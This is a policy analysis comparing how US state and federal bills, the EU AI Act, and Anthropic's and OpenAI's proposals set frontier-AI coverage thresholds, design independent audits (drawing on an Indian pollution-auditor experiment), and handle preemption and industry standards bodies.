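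The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to aim for a threshold that covers every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking gains in efficiency into account. If those gains made dangerous models cheaper to train, it would make sense to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do so. European officials have more freedom because they can place an individual model under the strictest duties even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold.

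### The lines compared

Illinois copied its thresholds from California, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions in California, New York and Illinois "materially identical." The federal bill and the plans from Anthropic and OpenAI differ more. Anthropic (2026) gave exact figures in its June framework, but it had offered its July 2025 figures only as examples from internal discussions. OpenAI's Lehane gave no figure.

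| Law or plan | Test for the model | Test for the company | Do affiliates count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP **and** at least $100 million in computing costs, with lower lines for fine-tuned models | None | No company test |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue last year, for the heavier duties | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue last year, for the heavier duties | Yes |
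| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue last year, for the heavier duties | Yes |
| EU AI Act (strictest duties) | Presumed at 10²⁵ FLOP, **or** officials designate the model | None | No company test |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 36 months, large: over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI spending; very large: over $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion | Yes |
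| Anthropic, July 2025 | A mix of compute, cost and test results, without figures | Around $100 million in yearly revenue, **or** around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, **or** over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Not stated |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | "Most capable systems" | A "handful of well-resourced laboratories" | Not stated |

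SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the European threshold of 10²⁵. To count the models above each, CSIS relied on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the European threshold covered about six times as many. CSIS infers from this count that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which would exempt Anthropic, the law's main supporter among the developers. More likely, the count is incomplete because Epoch had no estimate for some of the largest models.

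Since 2025, Anthropic has raised its proposed revenue threshold from about $100 million to $500 million. The new figure would spare a challenger earning $300 million unless it also spent more than $1 billion a year on research. A company trying to burden mid-sized rivals would do the opposite, although the earlier figure was only an example. Anthropic's compute threshold has moved the other way, to a tenth of the one in the American laws. Because the revenue and spending tests still apply, the lower compute threshold would add only well-funded developers that train smaller models. Some of those developers compete with Anthropic, and some of their models may be dangerous, so the choice is consistent with either self-interest or concern about safety.

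Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. CSIS connects the $5 million figure to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train. A threshold that low could reach the cheap competitors that leading American companies have most reason to fear. The amended act replaced both figures with $500 million in revenue, so a low-revenue developer of a cheap model now escapes the heavier duties. That is evidence against the view that incumbents wrote the final scope clause to keep out cheap rivals.

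OpenAI's "handful" can't be tested this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and a threshold that covered three companies would have very different effects from one that covered ten. OpenAI has supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, so $500 million is a reasonable guess at the threshold it would accept. But Lehane also wants the federal rules to be "capability-based." A small laboratory with a dangerous model would meet a capability test without being well resourced, and he doesn't say in his article which test would take precedence.

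### Four companies and three tests

Suppose four companies have each trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each company's revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years. The first is a giant that earns almost all its revenue from AI. The second is a challenger that is becoming a serious competitor. The third is an open-weight laboratory that gives its models away and is funded by investors. The fourth is a conglomerate that earns most of its revenue from other businesses and has a modest AI division.

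| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $40 billion | $15 billion | Heavier duties | Very large | Covered |
| Challenger | $600 million | $500 million | Heavier duties | Large | Covered |
| Open-weight laboratory | $15 million | $1.2 billion | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Conglomerate | $80 billion ($100 million from AI) | $300 million | Heavier duties | Lowest tier | Not covered |

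All three tests cover both the giant and the challenger. The state laws treat a company with $600 million the same as one with $40 billion, but the federal bill puts the giant and the challenger in different tiers. Under that bill, both would have to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor, but only the giant would need a licensed outside organization to judge whether its safeguards were adequate (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

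The federal bill's higher tier covers only developers that meet both a spending test and a revenue test, and the open-weight laboratory meets only the first. Over three years it spends $3.6 billion on AI, well above the bill's $1 billion threshold, but it earns only $45 million and the bill requires more than $50 million. If it sold another $2 million worth of services a year, it would move up a tier. Anthropic's plan requires a developer to meet only one of its tests, so the laboratory's spending is enough. This is the widest disagreement in the table, and a suspicious reader will notice that Anthropic's version covers a rival that gives away what Anthropic sells. The safety case for covering it is just as plain, since a laboratory doesn't need customers to build a dangerous model. An open-weight laboratory that spent only $400 million a year would fall outside Anthropic's plan but still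 have the lighter duties under both the state law and the bill.

An earlier version of the federal bill, the June discussion draft, would have exempted the laboratory entirely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under that draft, a company needed at least $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. By July, the revenue floor applied only to the large tier.

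The conglomerate faces the heavier duties in California because SB 53 counts all of its revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Anthropic's plan counts only AI revenue, so it exempts the conglomerate. The federal bill puts the conglomerate in the lowest tier because its three-year spending of $900 million is just below the threshold for the next tier.

These results also depend on how much compute each developer used for training. If all four had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none would have duties under SB 53 or the federal bill, but Anthropic's plan would still cover the giant, the challenger and the laboratory.

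### Whether exempting small firms answers the moat charge

A regulatory moat depends on burdening startups, and exempting them removes most of that burden. New York also divides the running costs of its AI office among the large developers. Most AI startups don't train frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the New York law.

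This largely refutes the charge as Sacks made it, at least for the direct duties in these laws. A few of the startups he had in mind might train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but they would owe only a short report and an account of any serious incident, which is a small burden for anyone who can afford such a training run. The charge may still hold for companies that are about to cross the threshold, companies that will end up above it later, and companies that bear costs from the laws without being covered by them.

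#### The cliff

A challenger whose revenue passes $500 million takes on all the heavier duties at once. Using the figures from the earlier flat-rule example, it would need another $60 million in sales to recover the cost, so it would make less profit with revenue between $500 million and $560 million than at $500 million.

Some companies in other fields keep themselves below regulatory thresholds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to report on their internal financial controls and have an auditor attest to them. Regulators repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies stayed small on purpose during the postponement. These companies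 invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would tend to hold down the share price and therefore the float.

France has a similar threshold at 50 employees, where many labor laws begin to apply, including the duty to set up a works council. Far more French firms have 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how costly the laws must be to produce that pattern, and finds them equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. It puts the loss to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The cluster of firms just below 50 can be counted directly, but the estimated loss depends heavily on the economic model.

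In France, small firms gained the most from the threshold and large firms lost somewhat, which supports the case for exemptions. But the threshold also discouraged some of the exempt firms from growing, which a large company with a promising young rival might hope for.

I don't expect frontier AI companies to behave much like French manufacturers with 49 workers, because the AI companies grow too fast. A company growing by 10% a year would take about fourteen months to get from $500 million to $560 million, while one that doubles every year would take about two months. Few investors would let a challenger turn away customers to save $30 million.

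A compute threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may keep their models just below such a threshold, and that regulators would then have to investigate training practices with no gain in safety. They offer no data for this prediction. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would lose little performance and avoid every duty in the American laws.

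The threshold also burdens a newcomer more than a company that has long been above it. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their safety frameworks years ago, but once the federal bill had been in force for a year, a developer that became "large" would have 90 days to publish one and hire an auditor.

#### Lines that cover more companies over time

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year, even if the law doesn't change. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the developers of those models will be far behind the frontier by then.

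For now, most of them would face only the lighter duties, since the heavier ones also have a revenue threshold. But a legislature could later add duties to the lighter tier while still assuming it covers only three or four companies. A plan with a fixed compute threshold deserves more suspicion on this point than one with a regular review. Anthropic's plan includes a yearly review and adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation.

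#### Costs below the line

The rules can still affect exempt companies indirectly. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, tell New York businesses that the act doesn't cover most of them but may affect them through "vendor diligence," the checks companies make on their suppliers. Large developers may also raise their prices, passing part of the cost of compliance on to the startups that build on their models.

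Scope clauses don't mention these costs, and nobody has measured them for the AI laws. They are probably small compared with what a startup already spends on computing, but an exemption from the state's paperwork doesn't remove them.

### Dangerous models below the line

Exempting startups can answer the charge that a company wants regulation to hold back competitors, but it can also weaken the law by leaving the public exposed to dangerous models from those startups. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

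Some evidence soon supported Newsom's objection. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Such models give better answers when they have more time to reason about a question, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't count that time.

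Writing before Ball joined the White House science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply its thresholds to companies rather than models. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company meets the threshold, the law can also cover its small models and its conduct.

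Their case rests more on safety than on fairness to startups. A rule about individual models could miss some of the worst failures because they don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage monitoring systems. A developer might also have a powerful agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

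They also think companies are easier to track than computing. Officials who use a compute line must decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to produce synthetic training data, and two states could decide differently about the same model. The problem with a capability line is worse, because if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

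But their proposal does not solve Newsom's problem. A laboratory that spends $50 million on a specialized biological model would escape a $1 billion threshold, however dangerous the model was. Lehane expects advanced capabilities to spread beyond "a few frontier laboratories," including to open models, yet he wants the frontier rules to apply only to a handful of companies. Both positions can be right if those companies always reach dangerous capabilities first and the rest of society uses the interval to prepare. A plan that relies on this should cover what happens when the interval ends. Anthropic partly addresses this in its plan by accepting that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

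The most direct remedy is to let officials extend the rules to a smaller model when they have evidence that it is dangerous, as they can in Europe. An early version of California's SB 53 included a weaker provision, which lawmakers later dropped. It would have had the attorney general report to the Legislature if less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, but covering those developers would still have required a new law.

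Letting officials designate smaller models for regulation would close the safety gap, but it would partly reopen the question of whether the rules protect large developers from competition. Large developers would have a strong incentive to send officials alarming evidence about cheaper competitors, some of it true. The risk of misuse would depend largely on whether the law required independent testing before a designation and let the smaller developer challenge it.

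## Step two: check who audits, who pays and what is published

Most plans that bind large developers also require them to let an outsider check their work. The check restrains a developer if it might fail and if someone who matters to it would find out. A developer that expects an auditor to ask for its tests of biological weapons risk, and expects customers to read the answer, has a good reason to run the tests. But if the developer picks its own auditor, decides what the auditor sees and keeps the report private, it can be almost sure of passing and still gets a certificate to show banks and hospitals.

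Five questions help a reader judge an audit clause:

1. What does the auditor examine? The clause may call for a compliance audit, a technical evaluation or both.
2. Who chooses the auditor, and who pays? An auditor who wants the company's business next year has a reason to be gentle this year.
3. What access does the auditor get? Reading a company's reports reveals much less than testing its models or talking to its staff.
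4. What may the auditor publish? A finding that only the company sees puts little pressure on it.
5. Who writes the standard? A company that writes its own can choose one it already meets.

The first question is what the auditor examines. If a framework promises very little, an audit of compliance with it is of little use, even if the answers to the other questions are good.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

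The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit and send the results to the regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years, 2009 and 2010. For about half of the plants, which they picked at random, they changed the rules:

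- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. Those auditors reported that 7% of the plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they were writing down whatever number let the plant pass.

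Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it didn't. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so a few dishonest auditors can't explain the old results. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

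For AI policy, the experiment supports clauses that take the choice of auditor away from the company, pay auditors from a common fund and have someone else repeat part of their work. It gives much less support to certifying auditors, because Gujarat already did that before the experiment. The plants got all the changes as one package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A plan that adopts random assignment but leaves out the repeat checks may not get the full effect.

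Auditors could face more pressure to please their clients in AI than they did in Gujarat. There are only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so an auditor who offended one could lose a tenth to a fifth of its possible clients. Repeat checks would also be harder, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Rerunning some of the tests would still expose a careless evaluator. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Without such a regulator, the plants might have ignored even honest audits.

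### The two company plans, clause by clause

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint contains two separate checks by private outsiders, in addition to CAISI's own evaluation before release. Anthropic's framework from the same month has one.

| | OpenAI: yearly compliance audit | OpenAI: periodic technical assessment | Anthropic: independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with safety requirements, including the company's own framework and internal controls | Progress toward AI that speeds up its own development, internal use of powerful models, security and safeguards | The company's risk report, its models and its safeguards |
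| Who chooses and pays | The developer retains the auditor | CAISI certifies the assessors; choice and payment not stated | The developer engages the evaluator; pooled funding and random assignment are options |
| Access | Not stated | Not stated | Unredacted reports, the most capable models and reasonable answers to questions |
| What becomes public | Not stated | Findings go to CAISI; publication not stated | The evaluator publishes a review |
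| Who writes the standard | "Common standards," with no author named | CAISI | Government would publish standards for evaluators and might license them |

The companies have nearly opposite ideas about what an outsider should examine. OpenAI's yearly auditor would check only whether a company kept its promises and followed the law. The periodic assessment partly makes up for that by examining the models and safeguards themselves. Under Anthropic's framework, the company would certify its own compliance, with penalties for material misrepresentation, and an outside evaluator would judge how dangerous its models were. The evaluator could report that a model was too dangerous even if the company had followed its framework. But no outsider would routinely check whether the company had run every test it promised. A law could easily require both kinds of check.

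Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would choose and pay their yearly auditors, much as in Gujarat's old system. The auditor must be an "independent third party," but the blueprint doesn't define independence or restrict switching to a friendlier auditor. CAISI would certify the technical assessors, which would keep out unqualified ones, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified and still misreported. The blueprint would also let CAISI give grants to new assessment organizations, which might make them somewhat less dependent on developers' fees.

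Anthropic takes the problem more seriously. Its framework warns of "evaluator shopping," in which a company seeks the least demanding evaluator. Under its proposals, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, "particularly in high-stakes cases." A common industry fund could pay the evaluators, who might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. These proposals are the closest in either plan to what worked in Gujarat.

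Most of these safeguards are optional, however. Anthropic would *require* developers to engage an evaluator that has no financial interest in the company and whose reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. It says that agencies *could* assign evaluators at random and that safeguards *could* include pooled funding. A legislature could enact everything Anthropic would require and still leave the developer choosing and paying the evaluator. Even the ban on a financial interest may not prevent this, because a lawyer might read it as covering shares and loans but not fees.

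Small differences in wording can matter most in the terms on access. In November 2026, OpenAI let staff from four research organizations into the company as "embedded assessors." Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's access clause is better than none, but "reasonable responses to relevant questions" wouldn't guarantee interviews or access to messages either.

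Anthropic's plan is stronger on publication. The evaluator would publish a review of the company's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, even about how the company behaved during the review. OpenAI's plan would make developers publish the findings of CAISI's evaluation before release, along with their response. It has no similar requirement for the yearly audit, so a customer might learn only that the audit had taken place.

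OpenAI's blueprint has CAISI, rather than developers, write the methods for technical assessments, though CAISI would also work with developers on measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development. The Institute for Security and Technology's objection that many of the necessary methods do not yet exist also applies to Anthropic, which concedes that there is no mature group of independent evaluators. Anthropic proposes starting with one outside opinion within six months of the law's passage and building up from there. An early review by an imperfect evaluator could be useful if readers can see its reasoning, but it could mislead them if they see only a passing result.

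### The October draft bill

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page draft leaves some of the penalties blank. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates the June framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

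Outside evaluators would assess a developer and its models every 180 days. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a report by Politico, describes three further clauses:

- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department.
- Developers could pay them, provided that the payment didn't depend on the result.
- An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

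The payment clause would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it wouldn't stop the developer from hiring another evaluator after a harsh one. Suppose an evaluator charges a developer $2 million per assessment and does two a year. A harsh report wouldn't affect the current fee, but it would put $4 million a year in future fees at risk. Gujarat's plants had the same leverage over their auditors, and the researchers removed it by taking away the plants' choice of auditor as well as changing how auditors were paid.

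The 72-hour clause is useful because it would require the evaluator, who may be the only outsider to have seen the evidence, to report directly to the government. But as Politico describes it, the 72 hours begin only when the assessment ends. An evaluator who discovered an imminent danger in the second week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. Starting the 72 hours at the discovery would be a simple improvement.

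The most serious weakness concerns who can be an evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, lets them certify themselves, and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." But in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act because auditors would be employed on a continuing basis and have better access to information.

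Anthropic had some reason to be wary of giving officials more power. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. An official who licenses evaluators could use that power to keep out fair ones. Bullock makes a similar allowance for the draft's limits on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, though he still considers licensing the bare minimum. But distrust of officials doesn't explain leaving out random assignment. Anthropic had suggested in June that registered evaluators be assigned by lottery and paid from a common fund, which would give officials much less discretion than licensing.

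Cimino said that proposals on evaluators would come soon and that the company was still thinking through how to prevent shopping for a lenient evaluator. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite part of the draft. It would be unfair to treat the unfinished draft as Anthropic's final position, but it does show that the company put other clauses into legal language before the June safeguards against evaluator shopping.

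### Audit rules in Congress, Illinois and California

The FRONTIER Act has firmer rules. A large developer would still choose its yearly compliance auditor and could pay it for the work, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would have to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches," a standard that is demanding in accounting but requires fairly little here because AI auditing is so new.

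The bill's rules are more inventive for the organizations that would judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards are adequate. To get a license, an organization would propose its own tests and methods, and a Commerce Department official would have to find that these were adequate and that the organization was independent of the AI industry. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the organization could lose its license if a model it had verified proved unsafe, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

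This gives evaluators something to lose by being lenient, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. The Gujarat checks could catch a false reading within weeks, but an official under the FRONTIER Act might learn of a lenient assessment only after an accident. The bill would be stronger if CAISI rechecked assessments at random.

OpenAI announced on September 15 that it supported parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. But OpenAI's blueprint had already called for one in June, so the new element was its support for a bill that Congress could pass.

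Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. OpenAI supported it, and the blueprint names it among the laws that should be the foundation for federal legislation. The audit requirement goes further than making developers publish a framework and report incidents, but Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that developers will have to hire the auditors themselves. Gujarat's plants did the same before the experiment.

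California has put more effort into overseeing the checkers. The state will soon start designating and supervising independent organizations that verify AI risks, the idea behind SB 813. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, backed the bill early. An early version would have made verification voluntary and given developers that obtained it some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would have made a verifier's approval more valuable to developers and lenient verifiers more attractive. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began as a plan to have auditors enroll with a state agency and to give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

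The two approaches complement each other. Illinois creates demand for audits, and California's rules could help exclude bad auditors. Neither approach includes the part of the Gujarat reform that cut the tie between auditors and the companies they audited.

### Bodies that the industry would run

Some developers would rather create a private organization to do the checking. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers and charges them for it. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the new body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them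 would become a condition of selling in the United States. Startups would be exempt.

As proposed, this compares well with a compliance audit, because the testers would examine the models themselves. Independent technical experts would make up most of the board, and industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis argues that the body needs a lot of money to hire good people and buy enough computing power. If the developers all paid into one fund, no single company could dismiss the body for a harsh result. In Gujarat, however, the plants had no say over the pool. If the leading developers could together cut the new body's budget or choose its independent board members, it would still depend on the industry, though not on any one company.

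FINRA is a less reassuring model than it sounds. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that it enforces laws passed by Congress, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees and approves its work. AI has no equivalent federal law or agency. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial rules, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the commission's oversight.

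OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The claim that they would go ahead without government oversight is unconfirmed. It comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and who expected a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's reported name and notes that the laboratories had first wanted federal oversight. If the report is right, the companies have kept FINRA's funding model but dropped the government supervision that makes FINRA more than a trade association.

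Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so he has an obvious interest, but he was right to ask who would write the rules and take part. Hassabis gave the worry some support when he told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have." A company that the body didn't consider important enough to test might find it harder to win customers. But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, so the largest companies don't all expect to benefit.

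The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, is weaker still. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers of controls and audits: internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, outside auditing and board oversight. A signatory that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would break no law. In November, ten AI companies and several governments signed a separate declaration, the Paris call, which includes a promise to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the declaration will be enforced. Such promises are better evidence of what companies find acceptable than of what they will do when a test delays a product.

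### When evaluators depend on developers

The best-known disclosure of a financial tie came from Epoch AI, the research group whose estimates CSIS used to count models. In December 2024, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. It did so at about the time OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

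Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the group should have been more open and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. The case shows why a law should forbid contracts that hide who paid for a test, even though the disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch altered a result. Anthropic's framework partly covers this by suggesting that evaluators disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and shareholdings.

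An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as money. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has said that it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The access matters more than the credits, because an evaluator needs a company's permission to see an unreleased model, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse access the next time. Pooled funding wouldn't solve that problem, but a legal right of access would, if the law also kept the developer from choosing the evaluator.

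## Step three: read the terms attached to the safety rules

The 1965 cigarette law required health warnings, but in return tobacco companies got a ban on state and local advertising controls, which anyone who judged the law by its warnings would have missed. Plans for AI regulation come with similar terms. These determine which other laws no longer apply, who can stop a model, who can sue, whose products customers may buy and what competitors may agree among themselves.

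None of these terms is improper in itself. A company can write each one to protect mostly the public or mostly the company, and the difference may be only a phrase.

| Term | Generous clause | Self-serving clause |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Federal law sets a minimum, and states may go further | State laws lapse at once, before the federal rules work |
| Power to stop a model | An official can halt a dangerous model quickly, and a court reviews the order soon afterward | Nobody can halt a release, or only on proof that is hard to get in time |
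| Liability | A careless developer still pays for the harm it causes, even if it followed the rules | Nobody can sue a developer that passed its audit |
| Limits on rivals' products | Any developer can get the test that buyers require | The rule singles out a rival's country or business model |
| Antitrust exemption | Competitors may discuss a short list of safety subjects, with an official present | Competitors may cooperate on "safety," with no limit on what that includes |

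### Two bills for comparison

A company's plan is easier to judge next to a text that no company wrote. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same broader framework.

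Companies had some influence on both, but it is hard to establish how much. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that parts of the June draft came from older bipartisan bills, including one that would make CAISI permanent. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a statement from NetChoice, a technology industry group, attacking the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". That attack suggests that the industry didn't write that part. Altman met congressional leaders in the week the draft came out, but the meeting is weak evidence about who wrote which parts.

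Industry's clearest influence is indirect. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as California's SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and wants stricter rules, describes such figures as a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. The bills therefore reflect what legislators thought they could pass. A company plan that matches them may still be too weak, and a weaker one needs a good explanation.

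### Preemption

Companies that want relief from state AI laws have few options besides Congress. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026, that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

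OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism." States try out the rules first, Congress adopts them nationally, and states then stop regulating that subject, though they can still regulate others such as youth protection and environmental policy. Preemption would come with the "comprehensive federal framework in place." That could mean the day the president signs it or the day CAISI has working tests, and those dates might be years apart. Adding one sentence would solve the problem, for example one that keeps state laws in force until the Commerce Department certifies that the federal system is running.

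Anthropic's June framework is much more protective of the states. Even under a strong federal law, preemption would cover only functions Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Courts would resolve unclear wording in the states' favor. However, Anthropic made its own plan the standard for the federal law, which would have to match "the strongest measures proposed in this framework."

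The two bills fall between these positions. The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, but only for three years, after which the companies would have had to ask Congress to renew it. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws and regulate businesses that use AI. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, state attorneys general who opted in would also receive the companies' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

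In November, Trahan began reworking the bill so that it would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

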